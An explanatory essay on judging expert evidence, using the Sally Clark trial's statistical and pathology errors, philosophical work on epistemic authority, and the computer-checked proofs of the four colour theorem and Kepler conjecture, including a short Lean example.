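Christopher Clark died in December 1996 at 11 weeks old, and his brother Harry in January 1998 at 8 weeks. Alan Williams, a Home Office pathologist, examined both bodies. According to *Clark, R v* (2003), in which the Court of Appeal explained why it had freed Sally Clark, Williams first attributed Christopher's death to a lung infection. After attributing Harry's death to shaking, he re-examined the slides of Christopher's lungs and concluded that this death was unnatural too. Nobody had noticed signs of abuse while the boys were alive, so the verdict depended on the medical evidence.

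That evidence was thin. Two of the Crown's experts would have recorded the cause of each death as "unascertained". Shortly before the trial one of them, Michael Green, also abandoned the finding of bleeding in Harry's retinas, which had seemed to point to shaking. An eye pathologist for the defence had persuaded him that a mistake in preparing the slides had almost certainly produced the finding.

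The number came from Sir Roy Meadow, an emeritus professor of paediatrics. He was writing the preface to a large government-funded study of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS, or cot death), the sudden death of a baby with no cause that doctors can find. The study put the risk at 1 in 8,543 for families like the Clarks, who had none of three risk factors concerning the mother's age, smoking and the lack of a wage earner. Meadow told the jury to multiply 1 in 8,543 by itself, which gives about 1 in 73 million. With some 700,000 births a year, he said, two such deaths in one family would happen by chance about once a century. He compared it to backing an 80-to-1 outsider in the Grand National four years running and winning each time.

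The judge warned the jurors that courts do not convict people on statistics. But the medical testimony was technical and contradictory, and CAUSEweb's *I was quoting the statistics, I wasn't pretending to be a statistician* suggests that the jurors would at least have understood the odds.

### Why 1 in 73 million was wrong

To find the chance that two events both happen, one multiplies the chance of one by the chance of the other given that the first has happened:

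P(both boys die of SIDS) = P(Christopher does) × P(Harry does, given that Christopher did)

Meadow multiplied 1 in 8,543 by itself. That is correct only if the deaths are independent, meaning that one cot death in a family does not change the risk to the next baby. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) objected that nobody at the trial had produced evidence for this assumption and that there were strong reasons to doubt it, since unknown genetic or environmental factors may make some families prone to SIDS. Meadow's racing comparison hides this problem because the punter backs a different horse each year, whereas the Clark brothers had the same parents and lived in the same house.

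According to the statistician Dawid (2008), some studies put the rate of a second cot death at 1 in 1,700. Using that rate for the second factor gives 1 in 14.5 million, a probability five times the one the jury heard. Most jurors would probably have found this figure just as damning, so they needed an explanation of what such a number means as well as the corrected multiplication.

The expert's figure is an estimate of how often families like Clark's lose two babies to cot death. Some newspapers mistook it for the chance that Clark was innocent, an error called the prosecutor's fallacy. A ticket in Britain's National Lottery then had about a 1 in 14 million chance of winning the jackpot, yet nobody infers that a winner must have cheated, because successful cheating is even rarer. The jurors likewise had to compare how often two babies in a family die of cot death with how often a parent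 murders two babies. Both are very rare, and the jury had a figure only for the cot deaths.

Ray Hill, a mathematician, tried to make the comparison. He remembers shouting in bewilderment when he heard Meadow's figure in a news report, according to Times Higher Education's *Acquittal was just a chance in 73 million*. CAUSEweb reports that he estimated two deaths in a randomly chosen family are about ten times as likely to be SIDS as murder. On that estimate, about ten of every eleven families who had lost two babies in one of these ways would be innocent.

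Hill's ratio leaves out the medical evidence, which a jury has to add. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that the post-mortem findings were 20 times as likely after two murders as after two cot deaths. The odds would then move from 10 to 1 for innocence to 2 to 1 for guilt. That is a 67 per cent probability of guilt, which is far too low for a jury to be sure. Hill's ratio is also open to dispute. The philosopher Neven Sesardic argues that the advice the courts got from statisticians, including the Society, was problematic in each of its three steps.

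The claim about one double death a century had another fault. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) pointed out that the 1 in 73 million applied only to families with the Clarks' characteristics, while the 700,000 births included all families. The figure also covered only unexplained deaths, so it did not apply if either boy had died of an identifiable illness.

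### Checking one step without knowing the subject

The statisticians who objected needed only the multiplication rule and a record of what Meadow had said to show that the step was invalid, and that the error was probably large and almost certainly counted against Clark. They did not need a view on bruises or lung tissue. To work out the true frequency of double cot deaths, they would have needed data on families. Refuting a step in an argument is often much easier than finding out whether its conclusion is true, and it may require a different kind of expert. The case is consistent with Hardwig's claim that only someone with the relevant training can tell whether an objection is devastating, but the relevant training here was in statistics rather than paediatrics.

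One of the objectors, Professor Berry, had testified for the defence at the trial. He was a paediatric pathologist and one of the four editors of the study that Meadow was quoting, and he told the jury that simply squaring the figure was illegitimate. The jurors had heard the correct objection from someone better placed than Meadow to judge the figure, but ten of them still voted to convict. At Clark's first appeal, in October 2000, the judges agreed that the figure did not help in deciding whether the deaths were natural and called it "merely a distraction". They dismissed the appeal because they thought the rest of the evidence was overwhelming.

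A juror who had heard of the Care of Next Infant programme could also have questioned Meadow's figure without any mathematics. The health service ran the programme for parents who had lost a baby to cot death, and Clark had received counselling under it after Christopher's death. The Court of Appeal observed in 2003 that if second cot deaths were as rare as the figure implied, the whole programme was in effect wasted effort.

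Outsiders also make mistakes. In *Conviction by mathematical error?*, published in the *BMJ* less than two months after the verdict, Watkins (2000), a director of public health, called the conviction unsafe because of the figure. He was right to object, but by Dawid's account his remedy was also fundamentally flawed. Watkins wanted to disregard Christopher's death because it had drawn attention to Clark in the first place. Dawid replies that on this principle no court could convict anyone without evidence beyond what had led to the arrest, and that in any case it was Harry's death that had aroused suspicion.

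The Royal Statistical Society asked the Lord Chancellor to make sure that only qualified statisticians present statistical evidence. Its law group has since written four guides for legal practitioners, according to the Society's *Statistics and the Law*. The Royal Society's *The Use of Statistics in Legal Proceedings*, a primer for courts, is part of a series that judges helped create.

### The results that one doctor kept to himself

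The evidence that freed Clark came from laboratory tests on samples that Williams had taken from Harry's body. The laboratory had found *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common and often harmless bacterium, in several places, including the fluid around the brain and spinal cord, which is normally sterile. The fluid also contained white blood cells of a type associated with inflammation. A microbiologist wrote to Williams that the organism probably had not contributed to the death, and Williams agreed. He left the results out of his statements and testimony, and told the court that there was no evidence of acute infection.

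The jurors came close to learning about the bacteria. After hearing a defence expert, Professor David, discuss Christopher's blood tests, they asked, "Are there blood tests for Harry?" The Crown recalled Williams, who said that he could find no record of a sample for chemical analysis, and that blood from the post-mortem had gone for toxicology and probably for viral studies. The Court of Appeal found his answers accurate but thought it remarkable that he had not mentioned the bacteria. It summed up his practice as "If I can discount it, nobody else need consider it", though it did not think he was hiding evidence that he believed would clear Clark.

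At the second appeal a pathologist, Professor Morris, testified that overwhelming infection was the most likely cause of Harry's death. Dr Klein, a specialist in infectious diseases, replied that the data did not fit anything he had ever seen. The judges found the two equally impressive and did not choose between them, because they only had to decide whether the evidence might reasonably have changed the jury's decision. It clearly might have, so Harry's verdict was unsafe. Without that verdict, the doubtful evidence about Christopher could not support a conviction either. The judges quashed both convictions, adding that if the lawyers had fully argued the statistical point, it would probably have been a separate reason to allow the appeal.

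By then Clark had spent more than three years in prison. The experience seems to have done her lasting damage, according to the website Understanding Uncertainty. She died in March 2007.

Meadow made his mistake in open court, where anyone who understood probability could catch it. But even the most skilled expert could not have noticed results that Williams had not passed on. Berry said afterwards that defence experts are "completely dependent" on the original pathologist and the Crown for such material.

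### Plato's jurymen

The jurors in Plato's *Theaetetus* judge correctly but do not know, and Socrates seems to give two reasons why they lack knowledge. An orator cannot teach them the truth about a robbery in the short time the water-clock allows, and only someone who saw the robbery could know what happened.

A longer trial might turn the jurors' opinion into knowledge if the problem is the time limit set by the water-clock, but not if only an eyewitness can know. Nawar reports that scholars often find the passage grossly inconsistent, though he defends it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus* gives a third explanation, that the jurors lack knowledge because their belief is true by accident.

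The accident reading fits the Clark trial best. If the jury had convicted a guilty woman because of the 1 in 73 million figure, the verdict would have been true, but the jury would have convicted an innocent mother on the same figure just as easily. The eyewitness reading is too strict to be useful here, because under it the jurors would remain ignorant whether the experts' testimony was careful or careless.

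### What a novice can go on

Jurors still have to decide which experts to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other when she has no opinions on the subject that she trusts enough to use. He compares her to a juror who did not see the crime but can find out whether each of two eyewitnesses was really there and how good their eyesight is. He lists five sources of evidence about experts, and the jurors in Chester had some of each: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

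The jurors heard many *arguments* but could follow very few. Goldman says a novice may learn something from how well each expert answers the other's objections. This works best when the experts argue the same point back and forth, but Meadow's multiplication and Berry's objection to it took up little of a trial that was mainly about tissue samples.

Meadow's *credentials* were misleading. He had a knighthood and a distinguished career in paediatrics, but neither is evidence of skill with probabilities. Berry's editorship of the study was the relevant credential.

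On *interests and biases*, nearly all the experts had come to the case through one side or the other. David was the exception, because the Family Court had appointed him to advise on the welfare of the Clarks' third child. The defence called him only after he had reached conclusions that favoured it. He thought there was too little data to know why Harry died.

*Track records* are rare in this field. Anyone can see whether an astronomer predicted an eclipse correctly, but usually nothing happens after a cot death to show which pathologist was right about the cause. The jurors did know about the faulty slides and that Williams had reversed his opinion on Christopher. This was probably the best evidence they had about any of the experts, and it counted against Williams, on whom the others relied.

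The most common opinion among the experts was that nobody could say why the boys had died. They did seem unanimous about Harry's health, since no witness for either side suggested that he had been ill.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic than Goldman and argues for giving up the problem he set. It agrees with him that novices have little hope of settling an expert dispute by assessing the issue themselves. That is true of the haemorrhages in Harry's spine, but less true of the 1 in 73 million figure. To assess that figure, a novice in medicine needed to understand only one step, which someone in the courtroom had pointed out.

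### When agreement is evidence

The experts' apparent agreement about Harry's health was no stronger as evidence than one man's report. Nine of them had no evidence of infection because the tenth had not told them about it. If the Crown had called twenty more, they would have agreed for the same reason.

If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of the faults in a piece of work, and their errors are independent, both will miss 1 per cent of the faults (0.1 × 0.1). If they always miss the same faults, the second reviewer adds nothing and the figure stays at 10 per cent. In general, the joint rate is 0.01 + 0.09*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their misses, so a correlation of one half gives 5.5 per cent. Researchers now measure such correlations between AI models too. Anyone who multiplies the two 10 per cents without asking about *r* is assuming independence, as Meadow did when he squared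 1 in 8,543. A juror who noticed his error could still make the same mistake by treating experts who agree as independent checks.

Goldman argues that if a guru's disciples believe whatever he says, true or false, their agreement adds nothing to his word, however many of them there are. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it needs an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement can add something if she chose her guru carefully from several candidates, because her loyalty is then some evidence that he is reliable, even if she never questions him afterwards.

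Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that experts should to some extent avoid deferring to one another, because their agreement is then better evidence for outsiders. He does not claim that this makes any individual expert more accurate. An expert who copies an equally good colleague will be right just as often as before.

His proof uses Bayes's theorem. The probability that a hypothesis *H* is true, given that all the experts accept it, is

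P(*H*) × P(all accept *H*, if *H* is true) ÷ P(all accept *H*)

If the members of two groups of experts are individually just as likely to accept *H*, and the two groups are equally likely to agree on it when it is true, the numerator is the same for both. But the group whose members influence one another more will agree on *H* more often overall. This extra agreement, which can only come from cases where *H* is false, makes the denominator larger and the result smaller.

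If two doctors are each right 90 per cent of the time about a diagnosis that is as likely to be true as false, and they judge independently, they both accept a true diagnosis 81 per cent of the time and a false one 1 per cent of the time. A diagnosis they both accept is therefore true with a probability of 98.8 per cent. If the second doctor just copies the first, the figures are 90 and 10 per cent, and the probability falls to 90 per cent. The copying pair agree on the truth more often, so this example breaks the condition that both groups be equally likely to do so. In a second proof, Dellsén shows that the conclusion still holds as long as copying raises the experts' dependence by a larger factor than it raises their agreement on the truth. Here the factors are 1.22 and 1.11.

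Dellsén uses Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance to explain how a doctor can give an independent opinion without ignoring what a good colleague thinks. She may privately believe the colleague's diagnosis while basing her second opinion only on the symptoms and test results. He also grants that independence has drawbacks, such as a slower consensus, and that these may sometimes outweigh its value.

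The Clark case shows the limits of this kind of autonomy. The defence experts did not defer to Williams and rejected many of his conclusions, but they still shared his omission because their evidence had come through him. A pathologist also cannot be kept ignorant of everything that might influence him. The Court of Appeal insisted that he should learn of the competing explanations before he starts, because the examination may destroy the evidence that would decide between them. He can, however, record everything he finds, so that others can form their own view.

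### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

A novice who has found a trustworthy expert has to decide what to do with her own opinion. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a practical authority's directive replaces a person's own reasons for acting. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) applies this idea, called pre-emption, to belief. If I take someone as an authority, her belief is a reason that "replaces my other reasons" rather than adding to them. I am justified in treating her this way if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what she believes than by working it out for myself.

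Jennifer Lackey and Christoph Jäger reject pre-emption. Lackey sees an expert as an adviser, whose opinion is evidence that the novice should weigh with everything else they know. Jäger adds that a good authority should help people understand a subject, which is difficult if they have put their own reasons aside.

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false before anyone gives an opinion. An expert is right 90 per cent of the time on such questions, so her "yes" multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 9. A novice is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of her, so his opinion multiplies the odds by 1.5 if he says "yes" and divides them by 1.5 if he says "no".

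| The novice's own opinion | Confidence if he pre-empts | Confidence if he weighs |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the expert | 90% | 13.5 to 1, or 93% |
| Disagrees with the expert | 90% | 6 to 1, or 86% |

Weighing never reverses the expert's verdict, so the novice accepts it under either method and is right nine times in ten. But by weighing he also learns which verdicts are less reliable. Suppose he would agree to a risky operation only when at least 88 per cent sure. Under pre-emption he would accept every time, while under weighing he would seek a second opinion in the 42 per cent of cases in which he and the expert disagree.

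The calculation assumes that the novice knows how reliable he is. If he is right 60 per cent of the time but thinks he is right 95 per cent of the time, he will overrule the expert whenever they disagree, and his accuracy will fall from 90 per cent to 60. This is a good practical argument for pre-emption as a rule. Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann offer a more principled one. They treat pre-emption as a case of defeat, in which learning something about the source of one's reasons means one can no longer rely on them. A patient who learns that a better judge has given a verdict should set aside his own assessment of his symptoms. In many cases the doctor has already considered those symptoms, and a patient who adds them to her verdict counts them twice. The two judgments are then no longer independent, which the example assumed they were, and 90 per cent is the right answer in both rows.

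Even so, pre-emption suits a criminal court badly. Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, points out that if an expert is more likely to be right than I am, I should prefer her view to my guess, but it does not follow that I should believe it. Someone who is right 60 per cent of the time is a better guide than a coin toss, but no jury should convict on her word. Zagzebski answers that the authority is also better placed to judge whether to believe or withhold belief. Ward thinks this would satisfy a guru's disciple but not a juror, who must reach a verdict on the evidence she herself has.

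Ward's example is the trial of a man named Dallagher. A witness who claimed expertise in ear prints told the jury he was "absolutely convinced" that the defendant's ear had left a mark on a murder victim's window. The judge told the jurors they could convict on this evidence alone if they were sure the witness was right, and they did convict. The Court of Appeal ordered a retrial, but prosecutors dropped the charges because DNA from the mark was not Dallagher's. Ward finds no grounds for the jurors to have shared the witness's confidence, since nobody had properly tested the technique.

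The starting odds matter as well. If the claim in the example had begun at 10 to 1 against, which is Hill's ratio for double murder, the same expert's "yes" would have left it at 9 to 10, or 47 per cent. A defender of pre-emption can say that a competent expert allows for the starting odds before she speaks, but a juror has to hope that she did.

### Authorities who are plainly wrong, or outside their field

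Lackey's main objection to pre-emption is that if an authority's word replaces all my reasons, I have none left for rejecting it when it is outrageous. I can still reject it if I weigh it against my other reasons. Suppose a pharmacist tells a man to take 40 sleeping pills at once. If her word favours the dose being safe by 9 to 1, and his other evidence favours it being dangerous by 999 to 1, the odds are 111 to 1 that she is wrong.

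Those who favour pre-emption would also tell him not to swallow the pills. They think he should defer to the pharmacist only while he has good reason to think she is more reliable than he is on the question, and she plainly isn't when it comes to taking 40 pills. Constantin and Grundmann's version lets him use any evidence about her reliability. But he then needs a way to tell a mistake from a surprising truth. Many results in physics sound as absurd to a novice as the pharmacist's instruction, and the novice would be wrong to reject them for that reason. Someone who weighs the expert's opinion against his own reasons faces the same problem when he decides how much his sense of absurdity should count.

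The two sides agree about an expert who strays outside her field more closely than their theories suggest. Meadow was no authority on probability, so a believer in pre-emption had no reason to defer to his multiplication, and someone who weighs evidence should have given it very little weight. But it was hard to notice that he had left his field, because he took the figure from a medical study and gave it in the middle of his medical evidence, and the defence did not object. In 2003 the Court of Appeal thought that, if anyone had challenged the evidence, the wisest course would have been to exclude it. The trial judge could then have ruled on the number before the jury heard it, instead of warning them about it afterwards.

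## The four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture: proofs checked by computer

Unlike the Chester jurors, a mathematician who doubts a theorem can go through all the evidence herself, because the proof contains it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a proof that four colours are enough for any map, but nobody could go through it all because part of it was a computer calculation that took 1,200 hours. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture that wore out a panel of referees for similar reasons. For both theorems, researchers later wrote a second proof in a formal language, so that a small program could check every step.

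### Kempe's mistake

The four colour problem dates from 1852, when Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours seemed enough to colour any map so that no two countries with a common border share a colour. Each country has to be in one piece, and countries that touch only at a point may share a colour.

In 1879 the barrister Alfred Kempe published an argument that, according to Appel and Haken's account of the problem, contained most of the ideas of the eventual proof. If some maps need five colours, one of them has the fewest countries, and every map with fewer countries than that needs only four colours. Kempe proved that every map has a country with at most five neighbours (assuming, as one can, that no more than three countries meet at any point). He then tried to show that the smallest five-colour map cannot contain such a country, which would mean that no map needs five colours.

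For a country with three neighbours this is easy. We can merge it with one of them, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back. Its neighbours use at most three colours, so a fourth is free. If a country has four neighbours, they may use all four colours, say red, green, blue and yellow in order around it. Kempe followed the chain of red and blue countries that starts at the red neighbour. If this chain doesn't reach the blue neighbour, swapping red and blue along it frees red for the country in the middle. If the chain does reach the blue neighbour, it cuts the green neighbour off from the yellow one, so swapping green and yellow along the green neighbour's chain frees green.

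A country with five neighbours may need two colour swaps. Kempe overlooked that the first swap can break up the chain on which the second depends. His paper was short and the problem was well known, yet 11 years passed before Percy Heawood pointed out the error. This counts against Kant's view that errors in mathematics are easy to discover.

### An unavoidable set of reducible configurations

Appel and Haken kept Kempe's plan, but where he had used a single country with five neighbours, they used larger groups of countries, which they called configurations. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map of the relevant kind contains at least one of them. A configuration is reducible if one can show that it never occurs in the smallest five-colour map. Finding an unavoidable set whose configurations are all reducible therefore proves the theorem.

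They found their unavoidable set with a method called discharging. Each country gets a charge of 6 minus its number of neighbours, so a country with five neighbours gets +1 and one with eight gets −2. The charges always add up to 12. If a map has *C* countries (counting the surrounding sea as one), *B* borders and *P* points where three countries meet, Euler's formula gives *P* − *B* + *C* = 2. Three borders meet at each point and each border has two ends, so 3*P* = 2*B*, and eliminating *P* leaves 6*C* − 2*B* = 12. The left-hand side is the total charge, because each border counts once for each of the two countries it separates.

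Moving charge around cannot change this total, so some country always ends up with a positive charge. Suppose that every country with five neighbours passes a fifth of a unit to each neighbour that has seven or more. (Kempe had already dealt with countries that have fewer than five.)

- A country with five neighbours keeps some charge only if one of those neighbours has just five or six neighbours itself.
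- A country with six neighbours starts at zero and receives nothing.
- A country with seven starts at −1. To become positive it needs at least six neighbours of the five-neighbour kind, and two of those six must border each other.
- A country with eight starts at −2 and can receive at most 8/5, and larger countries fall further short.

So every map still in question contains a country with five neighbours next to one with five or six. These two pairs form an unavoidable set, but neither pair is reducible, so this set is not enough to prove the theorem. Appel and Haken made about 500 changes to their first version of the rules for moving charge, each time because the old rules had led to a configuration that looked unlikely to be reducible.

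To prove that a configuration is reducible, one lists the colourings that the ring of countries around it could have if something smaller replaced the configuration, and shows that swaps like Kempe's can turn each into a colouring that also works for the original configuration. The number of colourings roughly triples with each country added to the ring. Gonthier, in *Formal Proof*, counts about 20 million cases for a ring of 14 countries, the largest size that Appel and Haken needed. Lipton (2009), in *The Four Color Theorem*, thinks a human probably could not check even one of the configurations.

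The two men worked with their computer for years. By 1975 their discharging program was combining the tricks they had taught it into strategies that were often cleverer than their own. They then discarded it, because each improvement meant a major rewrite, and did the discharging by hand. In June 1976 they finished. They had analysed some 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand and more than 2,000 configurations by machine, on three computers, and the final proof uses 1,482 of those configurations. (Some accounts give 1,834, the size of the set before they trimmed it.)

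The journal's referees split the work in the same way. They checked the discharging from Appel and Haken's full notes, which takes a couple of months, and checked the reductions by running a separate program. Most of the later problems were in the part that people could read. Ulrich Schmidt, an engineering student who went through some of the discharging in the early 1980s, found an error, which Appel and Haken corrected and said did not affect the result. According to *Question about theoretical physics*, a post on a mailing list for logicians, someone else found many small mistakes in the diagrams but never finished checking them. Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1996), in *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem*, announced a simpler proof that used the same strategy and only 633 configurations, but still needed a computer. According to the mailing-list post, they had found it easier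 to prove the theorem again than to check the original proof.

### Tymoczko's argument

When Haken's son presented the proof of the four colour theorem at Berkeley in 1977, the audience split by age. Appel recalled that people over forty could not believe a proof by computer, while people under forty could not believe one with 700 pages of hand calculation. The younger group had reason to doubt, because a small chance of error on each page adds up over 700 pages, as it does over the contributions of 99 authors.

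The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko sided with the older group in a 1979 article, though he did not doubt the theorem. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct his argument as follows:

1. A traditional proof convinces mathematicians, they can survey it, and they could in principle write it out in a formal language.
2. Nobody can survey the proof of the four colour theorem, because checking the computer's calculations would take more than a lifetime.
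3. People accept those calculations because they trust the machine, and that trust depends on empirical facts about hardware and programs.
4. So an experiment fills a gap in the proof, and people know the theorem only a posteriori, meaning partly from experience. Tymoczko thought it was the first theorem of which this was true.

He concluded that philosophers had to give up four common beliefs about mathematics: that people know all its theorems a priori (by reasoning alone), that it has no empirical content, that it uses proofs and never experiments, and that its theorems are more certain than any in natural science.

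Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko uses "survey" loosely, sometimes to mean taking in a proof as a whole and sometimes to mean checking it line by line. Following O. Bradley Bassler, they call the first global surveyability and the second local surveyability. A reader can do either without the other. For example, anyone can check the 22 divisions that show 8,051 has no prime factor below 83 without seeing any pattern in them. Someone who understands Appel and Haken's strategy can also see why it would prove the four colour theorem without checking any of the configurations.

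### The replies

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. In Teller's view, if a good mathematician writes a proof that I can't follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and the same is true if a computer writes it. Doubts about errors are doubts about whether the proof is correct. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed with Tymoczko that computer calculation gives a proof an empirical element, but said this was nothing new, because human calculation does the same. Swart (1980) argued that it is reasonable to regard all mathematical truths as a priori, however people arrive at them, though he also proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem.

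Mathematicians do rely on one another's word, sometimes for a whole field. In 1981 Michael Freedman proved, without a computer, the four-dimensional case of the Poincaré conjecture, which characterises spheres among more general shapes. Quanta Magazine's *New Math Book Rescues Landmark Topology Proof* (2021) reports that few mathematicians understand his proof, that those who do are growing old, and that some have questioned whether it is correct. A group of topologists wrote a book to preserve the proof. Before the book, most people who used Freedman's theorem depended on experts in the way Hardwig described.

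Tyler Burge gave the most ambitious reply in 1998, beginning with memory. By page 40 of a long proof, a mathematician no longer has the argument of page 3 in mind and remembers only that she proved a certain lemma there. If relying on memory made her knowledge empirical, hardly anyone would know a long theorem a priori. Burge holds that she is entitled to rely on her memory without testing it first, unless she has a reason to doubt it. The reasoning she remembers supports the theorem without the extra premise that her memory is usually right.

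He then applied this to computers. Appel and Haken knew what their program did at each stage, and could have carried out any step themselves. On Burge's view, the machine did their reasoning for them, and they were entitled to rely on its result just as they could rely on a lemma they remembered. They had to test the program before using it, but the tests showed that the machine was working and were not premises in the proof that four colours are enough. *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori* describes Burge's similar view of testimony as a dramatic extension of Reid's and Coady's.

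Burge is more convincing about the parallel between memory and machines than about what follows from it. Someone who thinks memory supplies only empirical grounds can accept the parallel and conclude, with Detlefsen and Luker, that people know long proofs of every kind partly from experience. His argument also depends on understanding the program, so it wouldn't cover a neural network that only output the claim that all 1,482 configurations were reducible.

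### Which of Tymoczko's points survive

Tymoczko was wrong to draw a sharp line between the four colour theorem and earlier mathematics. Either long proofs were already partly empirical because mathematicians relied on memory and colleagues, or relying on a computer that people understand need not make a proof partly empirical. The theorem itself also has no empirical content. It is about maps, not computers, even if someone's reason for believing it includes facts about a computer.

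His claim about certainty is true in a weaker form. Appel and Haken's readers could be no surer of the theorem than of the programs, but a reader's confidence in a 700-page calculation is also limited by the care of whoever did it. Dag Prawitz agrees with Tymoczko that people know the theorem only a posteriori, but adds that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a human's.

He is still entirely right that nobody can survey the proof, and mathematicians mainly lose understanding as a result. Thomas wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* in 1998 that the result was "not yet fully understood", although he had helped to find the simpler proof. Appel and Haken conceded that there may be no proof that a human mind can fully comprehend.

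Gonthier also worries about programming mistakes in the reductions. Such mistakes are the most common cause of computer error, and rerunning the program will not reveal them. The referees' separate program was better protection, though two programmers can misunderstand the same definition. This problem became much harder to ignore with the Kepler conjecture.

### The Kepler conjecture and its referees

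In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges. It fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74.05 per cent. Hales announced a proof in August 1998, and his student Samuel Ferguson had done an important part of the work. They showed that any denser packing would have to contain one of about 5,000 arrangements of balls around a central ball, and used a computer to rule these out. This meant solving about 100,000 linear programs, which are problems of maximising a quantity under linear constraints.

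The proof consisted of about 300 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to about a dozen referees led by Gábor Fejes Tóth. After four years, he reported that the referees were 99 per cent certain of the proof but could not certify all the computer calculations. Robert MacPherson, one of the journal's editors, told Hales that they never would, because they had "run out of energy". The *Annals* still published the main part of the argument in 2005, and another journal published the full text in 2006.

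The referees' 99 per cent was a judgement by specialists who had spent years on the text and still could not vouch for the calculations. Hales did not want to leave the proof in that state, so in 2003 he started the Flyspeck project, whose name comes from the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". He expected it to take 20 person-years. While preparing the text for formalisation, Hales and his colleagues published a list of errors in the original, none of which invalidated the proof. They finished the formal version on 10 August 2014, and *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* appeared in 2017 with 22 authors. One part alone, the verification of several hundred inequalities, took about 5,000 processor-hours.

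### How a proof assistant works

Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose and leave out steps that a trained reader can supply. Aaronson writes in *Death of proof greatly exaggerated* that when mathematicians call a theorem "proved", they mean they have reached a social consensus that all the ideas are in place for a strictly formal proof that a machine could verify. Someone using a proof assistant writes out that formal proof.

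The user states the theorem in a formal language, in which every symbol has a fixed meaning, and supplies a proof in the same system. A small part of the program, the kernel, contains a short list of rules and accepts a step only if it matches one of them exactly. One typical rule takes a proof of "if A then B" and a proof of A, and returns a proof of B. HOL Light, which the Flyspeck team used for most of their proof, has ten basic rules and three axioms, and its kernel is less than 500 lines long.

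Nobody writes out long proofs in steps this small. Proof assistants come with search programs, called tactics, that try to fill in the steps, and a user can also take suggestions from a colleague or an AI system. None of these has to be reliable. In HOL Light, only the kernel can create an object of the type "theorem", so a faulty tactic can fail or waste time but cannot produce a theorem by breaking the rules. Coq (now called Rocq) stores the whole proof as an object that its kernel checks, and a different program can check the same object later. As with the factor 83, the worth of a formal proof doesn't depend on who found it.

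A small example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, another proof assistant, a user can write:

```
theorem even_sum (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m) (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first three lines are the statement. They introduce two natural numbers, *a* and *b*, and the assumptions that *a* is 2*m* for some *m* and *b* is 2*n* for some *n*. The conclusion is that *a* + *b* is 2*k* for some *k*. The last three lines are the proof.

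1. The two lines that begin with "obtain" take the numbers *m* and *n* whose existence the assumptions guarantee, and name the equations *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*.
2. The last line proposes *m* + *n* as the value of *k*. It remains to prove that *a* + *b* = 2(*m* + *n*).
3. The tactic "rw", short for "rewrite", replaces *a* by 2*m* and *b* by 2*n*, which turns the left-hand side into 2*m* + 2*n*.
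4. It then uses Nat.mul_add, a theorem from Lean's library, to expand the right-hand side into 2*m* + 2*n* as well. Both sides are now identical, and the tactic finishes with the rule that everything equals itself.

Lean builds a complete proof from these instructions, in which every replacement applies a rule, and passes it to the kernel. The kernel has also checked the library theorem's proof in the same way, down to the definitions of addition and multiplication. If the user had proposed *m* × *n* for *k*, the two sides would not have matched and Lean would have reported an error.

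But suppose she had typed 2 + *m* for 2 * *m* and made the same slip in the other two places. The statement would then be that if two numbers are each at least 2, so is their sum. That is also true, and the kernel would accept the proof after a small change to its last line. The theorem would still be called "even_sum", and the check would not reveal that it has nothing to do with even numbers.

### Gonthier's formal proof

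This approach to the four colour theorem was proposed before it was feasible. A *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), which a Stanford archive holds under the initials of the computer scientist John McCarthy, argued that the proof needed to use the computer more, not less. It proposed running a program once and using a computer to check a proof that the theorem is true if the program outputs "yes".

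Georges Gonthier, of Microsoft Research, finished formalising the four colour theorem in 2005. In 2000 he and his colleagues had proved in Coq that part of Robertson and colleagues' code was correct, but they still had to check that they had correctly stated what the code was supposed to do. Gonthier saw no way to settle this except by formalising the whole theorem, text and code together.

He wrote a program inside Coq that tests whether a configuration is reducible, and proved that whenever it returns "true" the configuration is reducible. Coq then only has to run the program to establish that a particular configuration is reducible. A proof with 20 million cases becomes two short steps: applying the general theorem and running the computation. This removes the worry about programmer error, since a mistake in the test would have blocked the proof that the test is correct.

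The reductions, which had caused all the philosophical trouble, took a few months of part-time work, while the graph theory took a few years. A human reader can see from a drawing that a closed ring of countries separates an inside from an outside, but Gonthier had to prove a version of this without pictures. He also found a simpler way to prove a step for which Robertson and colleagues had relied partly on a "folklore" theorem, one that specialists take for granted.

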